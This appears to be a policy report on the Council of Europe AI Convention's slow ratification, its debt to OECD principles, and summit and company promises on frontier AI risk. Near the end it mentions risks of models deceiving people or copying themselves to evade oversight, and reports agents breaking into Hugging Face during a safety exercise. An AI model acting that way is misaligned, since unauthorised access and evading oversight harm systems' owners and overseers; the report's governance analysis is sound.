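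The Dutch database is a copy, since states deposit their ratification papers with the Council of Europe. Its change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, shows that new entries appear between four days and a month after the event, so a ratification from October 2026 could be missing. That would not change the answer, because the Convention needed its fifth ratification by the end of June to be in force on 23 October, and the log contains only the EU's. Portfolio, using the Council of Europe's own table, also reported in September 2026 that only the EU had ratified.

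The Convention did not enter into force on 1 November 2025, although some web pages say it would. One is *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the BABL AI website. An update to the article, dated August 2025, says that the Convention had enough ratifications and that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova had all ratified it. None of the four has ratified it, and France has not even signed it. The only ratification on record came six months after 1 November 2025. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI texts, also describes the Convention as not yet binding in March 2026.

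Official wording can mislead too. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe's main web page on the subject, calls the Convention the first "internationally binding legal text" on AI. The phrase fairly describes the kind of text it is, but a reader could easily think that the Convention already binds somebody.

### Who has signed

The convention gained ten signatories on the first day, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, and eleven more over the next 21 months.

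| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union, Israel, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay |
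| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | |

Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members have signed the convention themselves. The EU's signature covers its 27 member states, none of which has signed individually. The remaining four members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, are outside the treaty.

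Unless an EU country decides to join on its own, the three required ratifications from Council of Europe member states have to come from the fifteen in the table. France, Germany and Spain would not count toward the threshold, although large European countries helped earlier treaties reach theirs.

Five of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations have signed. Okolo and Raji note that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part but had not signed by July 2025. Uruguay signed two months later and is still the only Latin American signatory, and no African state has signed.

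China, India and Brazil have not signed the Convention and could not have, because Article 30 opens signature only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft it. Under Article 31, other states can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the parties, and only after the Convention has entered into force. LexBlog describes the treaty as open to any state in the world with the signatories' unanimous approval, but this leaves out the requirement that it first enter into force. Slow ratification therefore prevents other states from joining, as well as leaving the signatories unbound.

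China has meanwhile backed a separate organisation. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian trade news report, describes an agreement signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create a world organisation for co-operation on AI. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, signed at first, and the number later reached 38. The agreement gives governments outside the Convention an alternative, but its larger number of signatories does not show that it is stronger, because sharing technology and running joint projects involve different commitments from those in a human rights treaty.

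### How the EU ratified first

The EU signed the convention in September 2024, and the European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025. The European Parliament consented to ratification in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the vote as consent to signature, but the EU had already signed. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, still had to approve, as the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua noted in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

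The whole process took twenty months, and the EU had an easier task than most signatories because it already had the AI Act. European leaders thought of the treaty as an extension of that act. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced at the signing in 2024 that the AI Act was "going global". A country that has to write new law before it ratifies could reasonably take longer.

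### The delay to the AI Act

The EU has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act. But the Act's most demanding duties, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). That law took effect on 27 July 2026, ten weeks after the EU ratified the Convention.

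For now, the delay does not breach the Convention, because the Convention does not bind the EU until it enters into force. If it entered into force on the earliest possible date, in February 2027, the EU would be bound for ten months before the high-risk duties applied to a bank that scores loan applicants, and for eighteen months before they applied to the makers of AI-driven medical devices.

The EU could partly answer a complaint about that gap. The AI Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and European Interest lists other EU laws that cover part of the same ground, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety. For example, a customer refused a loan by software alone already has rights under data protection law. Risk management under Article 16 of the Convention is harder to cover with existing law, because the EU has postponed the corresponding duties on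 companies.

Nobody may ever formally examine the gap, because even on the earliest timetable the EU's first report would be due by February 2029, after both of the new dates. The delay probably does more harm to the example the EU sets. The EU was the first signatory to ratify, relying on a law to do so, and then postponed the part of that law that matters most to people affected by companies' AI systems. A government that wants to wait could cite the EU's delay as a reason.

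### How long earlier treaties took

When the Convention opened for signature, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Eunews reported. They have not, but a two-year wait is not unusual. The two Council of Europe treaties that CAHAI presented as models, Convention 108 on personal data and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, also needed five ratifications each. Their dates below come from the Council of Europe's treaty lists.

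| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications 25 months later | Entry into force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | 28 January 1981 | 1 | 1 October 1985 | 4 years 8 months |
| Budapest Convention | 23 November 2001 | 4 | 1 July 2004 | 2 years 7 months |
| AI Convention | 5 September 2024 | 1 | Not in force | Over 2 years so far |

In ratifications, the AI Convention is well behind where the Budapest Convention was at the same stage and level with Convention 108, which many states later joined. To match the Budapest Convention's pace, it would need all four remaining ratifications by the end of 2026, which looks unlikely. It has until January 2029 to match Convention 108.

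The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Convention. Sweden, France, Spain, Norway and Germany brought Convention 108 into force, and Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania did the same for the Budapest Convention. Eight of those ten countries now belong to the EU and are leaving the AI Convention to the Union. The other two, Norway and Albania, have signed it.

Slow ratification is not unique to AI. Dozens of states signed a newer treaty, the United Nations convention on cybercrime, in late 2025, and three had ratified it when the American free-speech group FIRE published *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*. The treaty needs forty ratifications to enter into force. Three within about a year is faster than the AI Convention's pace, but the cybercrime convention has far more signatories.

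These comparisons all leave out treaties that stalled, such as the 1977 convention on product liability. After two years, a treaty that will succeed slowly looks much like one that will fail.

### Expressive hard law

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer and an analyst at the infrastructure company Meridiam in Washington, calls the Convention "expressive hard law" in an essay. According to Portfolio's Hungarian summary of the essay, this means that the Convention has the form of hard law but so far works mainly as a signal, because none of its institutions has started work.

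On this account, governments can present themselves as supporters of the first binding AI treaty and of regulation based on human rights as soon as they sign, and signing does not force them to change their laws. They have little reason to hurry to ratify, because they already have most of the reputational benefit and most of the burden is still to come.

The Portfolio article, which does not always separate Jimoh's argument from its own commentary, also suggests that governments might be avoiding the Conference of the Parties, which begins work once the treaty is in force. Governments now treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security, and they may not want the Conference's interpretation of the treaty to narrow their choices, particularly while competitors have accepted no similar limits.

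This is a plausible account of why states sign, but a less convincing one of why they then don't ratify. The looseness that makes the Convention easy to sign also makes it fairly easy to ratify. A government interested only in its reputation could ratify, do very little and gain more credit than from signing alone. For the theory to work, either governments must fear the Conference more than its powers seem to justify, or nobody must be watching closely enough for ratification to earn any credit. The second seems quite possible for a treaty this obscure.

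### Ordinary delay

Portfolio also gives a rival, more mundane explanation, which is that ratification takes time even when nobody objects. It may require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries, a check of existing law and sometimes new legislation.

North Macedonia, for example, signed the Convention in May 2026. The next steps were an analysis before ratification and work to bring national law into line, with experts and civil society groups taking part, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the flexibility the Convention gives states to adapt measures to their own legal systems. A government that plans this work before ratifying has a reason for delay unrelated to reputation, though announcing an analysis takes little effort and proves little until it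 is finished.

The Swiss government announced in February 2025 that it intended to ratify the convention, and asked the justice ministry to draft the necessary changes to Swiss law by the end of 2026. Public consultation and parliamentary debate come after that, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028 even if the work stays on schedule.

Parliamentary procedure is less of an obstacle to ratification in the United Kingdom. The government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but does not need a vote in favour. If the country still has not ratified the convention in a few years, the cause is more likely to be the preparation of domestic law or the government's priorities than a slow Parliament.

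Neither explanation fits the United States very well. The Biden administration signed the Convention four months before it left office. The signature may have been sincere, but the government and its policy have since changed, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

A few developments would help to tell Jimoh's explanation from ordinary delay.

- Preparation at home. If delay is ordinary, signatories should be publishing legal reviews, draft laws and dates, as Switzerland has. The treaty record lists only completed ratifications, so evidence of this kind has to come from each country's ministries and parliament.
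- The same government's record on other treaties. A country that ratifies comparable agreements within two years and leaves this one for five is not merely slow.
- What happens after approval. If a parliament approves the Convention and the government then fails to deposit the papers, parliamentary delay is no longer an explanation.
- Time. If the Convention still lacks five ratifications in 2029, it will have taken longer than Convention 108, and ordinary delay will be much harder to believe.

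On present evidence, ordinary delay is enough to explain most of the list. Six of the twenty signatory states joined in the months just before August 2025 or later, and even the EU, which had already written its law, took twenty months. Jimoh's argument may still prove right about some of the first signatories, which have had more than two years.

### Where four more ratifications could come from

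The EU's neighbours are the most likely to ratify next. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single-market law to them, and the AI Act is meant to be included. Seven other signatories are candidates for EU membership (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine), although Georgia's progress has stalled. Candidates have to bring their laws into line with the EU's. These ten countries would therefore be doing most of the legal work that the Convention requires anyway, and the same advantage let the EU ratify first.

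The postponement of the high-risk duties could slow some of the ten, since a government that plans to rely on its version of the AI Act may prefer to wait until the Act applies. But three ratifications from the ten would meet the condition on member states, and a fourth from anywhere on the list would bring the total to five. Entry into force by 2028 or 2029 is therefore fairly plausible without the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada or the United States.

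If the convention entered into force on those terms, it would have a Conference of the Parties, and new members could then be invited. It would mostly bind countries that already follow EU law on AI or are preparing to, and it would bind none of the countries outside the EU where the largest AI companies are based.

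## Why did rules on rights get as far as a treaty?

Governments have negotiated, adopted and signed the Convention, though it is not yet in force, and no other international rules on AI have got that far. The obvious explanation is that the earlier OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts developed into law. If so, the treaty's wording should draw on those texts, and most of the countries that accepted them should have signed the treaty.

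### The principles compared

The table sets the Convention's seven principles (Articles 7 to 13) beside their nearest equivalents in the 2024 version of the OECD Recommendation and in the UNESCO Recommendation, which has ten principles.

| Convention | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| 7: Human dignity and individual autonomy | Both appear in the list of values in the second principle | Dignity is a founding value; human oversight and determination |
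| 8: Transparency and oversight | Transparency and explainability; human oversight as a safeguard | Transparency and explainability; human oversight and determination |
| 9: Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| 10: Equality and non-discrimination | Non-discrimination and fairness (second principle); reducing inequalities (first principle) | Fairness and non-discrimination |
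| 11: Privacy and personal data | Privacy and data protection (second principle) | Right to privacy, and data protection |
| 12: Reliability | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security |
| 13: Safe innovation | Controlled environments for testing, in the advice to governments | No matching principle |

The overlap is nearly complete. Articles 14 and 15 also impose duties that adapt the OECD's advice to notify people and let them challenge an output.

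However, the drafters borrowed the topics of the OECD principles more than their wording. Most of the principles are addressed to the people and companies that develop or operate AI systems, while the Convention's articles are addressed to governments, so the drafters had to rewrite every principle.

The Convention also leaves out parts of the earlier, non-binding texts. The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth and sustainable development, survives mainly in the preamble, as does UNESCO's concern for the environment. The Convention omits UNESCO's advice against social scoring and mass surveillance, and is vaguer on this point because it leaves each government to decide which uses might need a ban.

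Similar lists do not prove that one came from the other. The OECD's Recommendation and the Convention's preamble both refer to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and equality, privacy and dignity were part of human rights law long before AI policy existed. The 116 ethical guidelines that CAHAI reviewed in 2020 shared many of the same themes, so the drafters could have written much the same list without the OECD.

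The European Union is another possible source. Hoxtell credits it with bringing several ideas from the AI Act into the treaty, including transparency requirements, duties in proportion to risk, and supervised environments for testing new systems. But the OECD had recommended controlled testing environments in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the Act. The treaty's provision on these environments, Article 13, may come from the OECD, the EU, or the OECD by way of the EU.

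### The definition, word for word

The definition of an AI system is much better evidence, because two groups of drafters would not arrive at nearly the same wording by chance. The OECD's version of November 2023 is 50 words long, and Article 2 of the Convention repeats nearly all of them in the same order. The Convention's drafters wrote out "artificial intelligence" where the OECD has "AI", replaced "is" with "means", and dropped a comma. The only other change is that a system's outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments in the OECD text and "may influence" them in the treaty. It is hard to think of a system that would fit one wording and not the other, and the drafters did not explain the change in their commentary on the article.

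According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty's drafters borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system because they respected the OECD's expertise and wanted countries to be able to apply several AI instruments at home without the same term meaning something different in each. A party may define AI systems more exactly in its own law as long as it does not narrow the treaty's scope. The Council of Europe's later *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, also relies on an OECD memorandum to explain terms in the definition such as "output".

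The OECD also influenced the idea of an AI system's life cycle, which the treaty uses throughout. The explanatory report lists eight examples of life-cycle activities, from planning to retirement, and cites the OECD's work as the inspiration. The list almost matches the OECD's, except that the drafters counted supplying a system and deploying it as separate activities.

Late in the talks, the drafters took the convention's definition of an AI system from the OECD's November 2023 revision, not the 2019 text. The clearest link in the wording is therefore to the OECD's later technical work, and it is little evidence of whether the 2019 principles led to a treaty.

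### What the drafters credited

In the preamble, the drafters named nine human rights texts, from the Universal Declaration to Convention 108 on personal data, but mentioned neither the OECD nor UNESCO. One line notes "relevant efforts" by other organisations. Treaty preambles commonly cite legal instruments, so the omission need not be a snub, but it fits a treaty that extends human rights law to a new technology.

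The explanatory report names more sources, listing seven items that the drafters took into account. These include the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations and three items from the Council of Europe's own bodies, among them a 2020 recommendation on algorithms and human rights. The other two are the AI Act and a pair of documents in which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, set out guidance for developers of advanced AI. The report separately lists three political declarations that "inspired" the talks. The G20's principles are on neither list.

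These lists do not measure influence, since a document could be included without having changed the treaty's text. The G7 documents date from 30 October 2023, when the negotiators had already produced three drafts. The report dates the AI Act's adoption to 13 March 2024, the day before the CAI issued the list of decisions from its final session. However, negotiators knew the Act well from its drafts, and it mattered a great deal.

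### Who accepted which text

The table counts the states that accepted each non-binding text and later signed the Convention themselves. It leaves out states covered only by the European Union's signature. The OECD figure follows Hoxtell, who counts 38 members and ten other states.

| Text | States that accepted it | Of these, signed the Convention | China accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | 48 | 10 | No |
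| G20 AI Principles | 19 | 4 | Yes |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 193 | 17 | Yes |

Ten of the twenty states that have signed the Convention had never adhered to the OECD principles. They are Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and San Marino. All ten belong to the Council of Europe, and that membership seems to have mattered more than whether they had adhered to the OECD principles.

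Outside the Council of Europe the pattern reverses. The five non-member states that signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) all adhere to the OECD principles. Okolo and Raji list Uruguay among the adherents that are not OECD members. Of the eleven non-member states that joined the negotiations, only the Holy See is not an adherent. This is the best evidence from membership that the non-binding principles helped make the treaty possible. But the Committee of Ministers had opened the talks to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the Council of Europe, and such states were also the most likely to adhere to the OECD principles, so their shared outlook could explain both their adherence and their involvement in the treaty.

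China accepted the G20 principles in 2019 and UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021, but its agreement to non-binding words on human rights did not lead to a binding commitment. It took no part in negotiating the Convention and could not have signed it. Nobody offered China the treaty, so its absence was not a refusal. According to Hoxtell, the Biden administration wanted like-minded democracies to agree on responsible government use of AI, and saw the treaty as a possible tool in its contest with rivals such as China. China's absence was therefore probably part of the treaty's appeal to the administration.

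Wide acceptance of soft law does not seem to lead to treaties. If it did, UNESCO's text should have produced one first. The Santiago Declaration of October 2023, the text that most clearly follows from UNESCO's, is also non-binding. According to Okolo and Raji, this Latin American declaration adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles. They also describe the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance, though they think it lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument.

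### Did the principles lead to the treaty?

The Council of Europe's ministers asked for a study of a legal framework five days before the OECD adopted its principles, which makes it harder to argue that the treaty grew out of them. Hoxtell traces the Council's interest back to the mid-2010s, when it began to examine AI's effects on society and concluded that some regulation would help. In February 2019 it held a conference on how AI might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The OECD had started its own policy work on AI in 2016. The two organisations knew they were working in parallel, and the OECD's Council told its digital policy committee to take the Council of Europe's work into account.

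In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed legal study of the treaty and its drafts, Stoyanova (2025) traces the treaty's origins to the ministers' decision of May 2019 and the Council of Europe's human rights mandate. She does not present the treaty as the next stage of the OECD's project.

So the principles did not start the process, but they may have helped it along. CAHAI argued that a binding instrument would usefully complement the non-binding ones, which suggests that officials saw the two as serving different purposes. That is a more modest claim than saying that non-binding instruments develop into binding ones.

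The Council of Europe would probably have produced a treaty even without the OECD principles. Its reasons for wanting one did not depend on the OECD, and included its record on cybercrime and data protection and its search for a distinctive role. The treaty's seven principles would have been much the same, since human rights law and dozens of other guidelines already contained them.

The OECD's definition would have been harder to replace. The obvious substitute was the AI Act's, but the EU had based that on the OECD's wording too. American and Japanese negotiators had already accepted the OECD's language and might have resisted a definition written by the EU. The likely result would have been some extra months of argument or a looser definition, and possibly the loss of a signatory outside Europe. This is guesswork, but it seems more likely than there being no treaty at all.

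### Other reasons the negotiations succeeded

Agreed wording made the treaty easier to write, but it does not explain why governments were willing to be bound by it. Five other explanations each give part of the reason.

One reason is that the Convention asks governments to accept very little in principle that they had not already accepted, because its drafters did not intend it to create new human rights. The explanatory report lists 25 human rights instruments to which the negotiating states may be parties, and each state applies its own set to AI. States bound by the American Convention on Human Rights therefore did not have to agree with states bound by the European Convention on what rights people have.

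Relying on existing human rights law probably kept the hardest argument out of the talks, but it doesn't fully explain why the rules became a treaty. UNESCO's Recommendation also rests on that law and stayed non-binding, and China has ratified several of the treaties on the list. The negotiators also argued for two years over who would owe what to whom, which suggests they were not only restating old duties.

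Another explanation is that the Council of Europe regularly writes treaties. The Convention is number 225 in its series. The Council already had the staff, procedures for including non-members and many legal standards to draw on. When its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) commented on the draft, it could recommend that terms such as "the rule of law" take their meaning from standards that the European Court of Human Rights and other Council bodies had already developed. A new forum would have had to develop much of this itself.

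The OECD could have sponsored a treaty on AI, but it had a different tradition and adopted a recommendation. It has developed about 460 legal instruments since 1961, and one of its categories is international agreements that bind their parties. The Council of Europe's habit of writing treaties explains why it tried to write one on AI better than it explains why the attempt succeeded, since the Council cannot make the United States sign. The habit also has limits, because framework conventions are the exception among the Council's treaties, as Stoyanova found when she went through the full list.

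Most of the negotiators were also on friendly terms, which helped. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia, which would have had a vote, in March 2022, a few weeks before the CAI's first meeting. Javadi argues that agreement was easier there than it would be at the United Nations, where governments' views are too far apart. He compares a future UN treaty on AI to the one banning nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states have not joined. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, which covers AI among other subjects, fits his argument so far, since Hoxtell counts it as soft law.

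Yet friendly governments disagreed sharply over companies and national security. They were also less alike than the phrase "like-minded" implies, since Azerbaijan and Türkiye negotiated alongside Norway. The governments that adopted the OECD principles in 2019 were at least as close in outlook, but they did not write a treaty.

Compliance was also easy for the two most powerful participants, the EU and the United States. Stoyanova quotes the EU's August 2024 decision to sign, under which the Union is to implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other EU law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), which proposed ratification, also opens with the AI Act. The United States already had rules for its federal agencies under President Biden's executive order.

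The treaty required little change from either government, partly because both had bargained for a text that matched their domestic law. That match proved fragile, because the executive order lasted only until January 2025. It also doesn't explain why Moldova or Andorra signed, since neither had anything like the AI Act, though a signature alone requires little of any government.

The last explanation is that negotiators exempted the subjects where binding rules would have burdened them most. The evidence for this is unusually good because anyone can compare the drafts and see that negotiators removed protections. Stoyanova concludes from the same drafts that the treaty's concrete level of protection fell during the negotiations.

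The OECD principles apply to companies as fully as to public bodies and contain no general exemption for national security or research. Governments could accept that breadth because the principles were not legally binding. When the same governments negotiated a binding treaty, they wanted a narrower scope.

Even so, exemptions do not explain why anyone wanted a treaty. The Council of Europe already wanted one when the draft covered almost everything. Negotiators also tend to remove the most burdensome duties from any treaty, including those that later fail, so exemptions in a successful one are not surprising. National security also fits this explanation poorly, because the United States wanted the treaty to cover it and the EU insisted on leaving it out.

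### Soft law in treaty form?

People who accept these explanations can still disagree about what governments achieved. Those who see the Convention as the point where soft law matured have a reasonable case. Governments agreed on a vocabulary in non-binding principles, used it for a few years, and then wrote much of it into treaty obligations. One of Hoxtell's interviewees described non-binding international work as a useful foundation for regulation at other levels. The drafters expected this development to continue, and wrote in the explanatory report that parties that at first choose not to apply the treaty's principles to companies should develop their approach over time.

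Stoyanova gives this side its best legal argument, though she writes about the treaty's force, not the OECD's influence on it. She reads the article on private actors as putting a positive obligation on each state to regulate companies, including by preventing harm, much as the European Convention on Human Rights already does. She also notes that the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets that convention, which could give loosely worded articles more force.

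Critics reply that the Convention is soft law in the form of a treaty. The explanatory report lets a party carry out its duties through non-binding measures, so a government could in theory meet a binding obligation with a document like the OECD Recommendation. Even Stoyanova admits that the treaty's two options for dealing with companies are hard to tell apart.

The critics are mostly right that Articles 7 to 13, read alone, require little that the OECD had not already recommended and leave each government wide freedom in carrying them out. But the treaty also requires parties to set up an independent oversight body, give people a way to complain to an authority, and report to the other parties within two years. The OECD text has no equivalent of these duties, and a party that ignored them would be in breach once the treaty was in force.

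### Which explanations hold up

One treaty is not enough evidence to judge how much each explanation mattered. The governments' negotiating papers might help, but they are not public. Stoyanova traces this secrecy to 1965, when the Council of Europe's ministers rejected a proposal to publish such papers and agreed that a report on each treaty could appear instead, as long as it did not reveal who had argued for what. The civil liberties group Statewatch has published some governments' comments on the zero draft, but they are from 2022, before the main bargaining began.

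The OECD Recommendation is the most useful comparison. The governments behind it included the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and most of the EU, which were also the main negotiators of the Convention. At the OECD, they used similar words and relied on the same human rights law, but chose a non-binding text. The clearest difference was the organisation they were working in, so the Council of Europe's role is the best-supported explanation of why anyone attempted a treaty. It does not explain why the United States and the EU accepted the result. The exemptions have the strongest evidence as an explanation for that, because the drafts and Hoxtell's interviews both support it.

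Some of the explanations overlap too much to separate. Compliance was easy for the United States because most companies were left outside the detailed duties, so the exemptions and the ease of compliance are largely the same explanation. Nearly all the non-European countries that shared the Council of Europe's outlook had also adhered to the OECD principles, so nobody can say whether the outlook or the principles led them to join the negotiations.

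Human rights law made agreement easier because it gave negotiators a set of duties they had already accepted. But the Council of Europe's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so any AI treaty it wrote was going to be about those. The two explanations are hard to separate, but rights may have been the subject of the first AI treaty mainly because the organisation most willing to write one works on rights.

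## What has been promised so far about frontier AI risks?

The Convention has no separate rules for frontier AI. Governments and companies have instead dealt with the severe risks of these systems through a series of promises that began in 2023, none of which is a treaty. Governments made some of these promises to each other at summits, and companies made others to governments and the public. The European Union and a few American states have since put some similar duties into law.

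### What governments promised each other

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China, the United States, India and Brazil, agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Participants were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

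The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop safety policies at home, which they recognised might differ. It is hard to think of an action that would clearly break such a promise. The declaration matters mostly because China and the United States both accepted its description of the danger, including the possibility that people might fail to control the systems they build.

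At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration with an annex on co-operation in safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. The Australian Government reprinted all three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers' statement is more specific. It describes how a model could pose a severe risk by helping a non-state group to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

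The UK Government described this in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as countries agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". That overstates the agreement, because the ministers only expressed an ambition to develop proposals, and their statement does not commit any government to adopt a threshold. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The most specific summit text on frontier risk was therefore issued without China, whose agreement had made Bletchley notable.

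The United States, home to the largest AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which started the summits, did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names reflect a shift in emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

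The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have also begun to talk directly. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further co-operation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. When Xi visited Washington that September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides are due to meet for the dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

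The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said it respected the American wording but kept referring to artificial intelligence.

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

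VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports American analysts' suggestions for how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. VOA cites an earlier incident of this kind, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

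Triolo argued that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent did this in China, the company would tell Washington, and Washington could tell Beijing before anyone there mistook the accident for a deliberate attack. The published accounts describe no obligation for either government to pass on such a warning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

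### What companies promised

Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a first set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. That October the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Seoul Declaration supported putting the code into practice. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk. Because the companies report on themselves, their answers are more useful for comparing their claims than for checking whether those claims are true.

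Companies made their most demanding promise in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The twenty signatories include the main American developers, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea. Three are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), although China's government did not join the ministers' statement.

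In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

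Suppose a company decides that its models must not seriously help people without scientific training make a biological weapon. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company might train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company would then assess the remaining risk and, if it was still above the threshold, would have to stop.

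The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. The Seoul text encourages companies to consult their home governments and outside evaluators, but largely "as appropriate". The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the latest promise, a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but no court can enforce it. External audit would go beyond the Seoul text, which lets companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. How much it adds will depend on whether the auditors are independent and can publish their findings.

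### Did the companies do what they promised?

The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. IBM and Samsung had published what METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls "similar documents". The other six had published neither: all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

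The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen companies against the Seoul text. In February 2025, within days of the deadline, it reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Some companies were only late, so compliance later became slightly better than this early result suggests.

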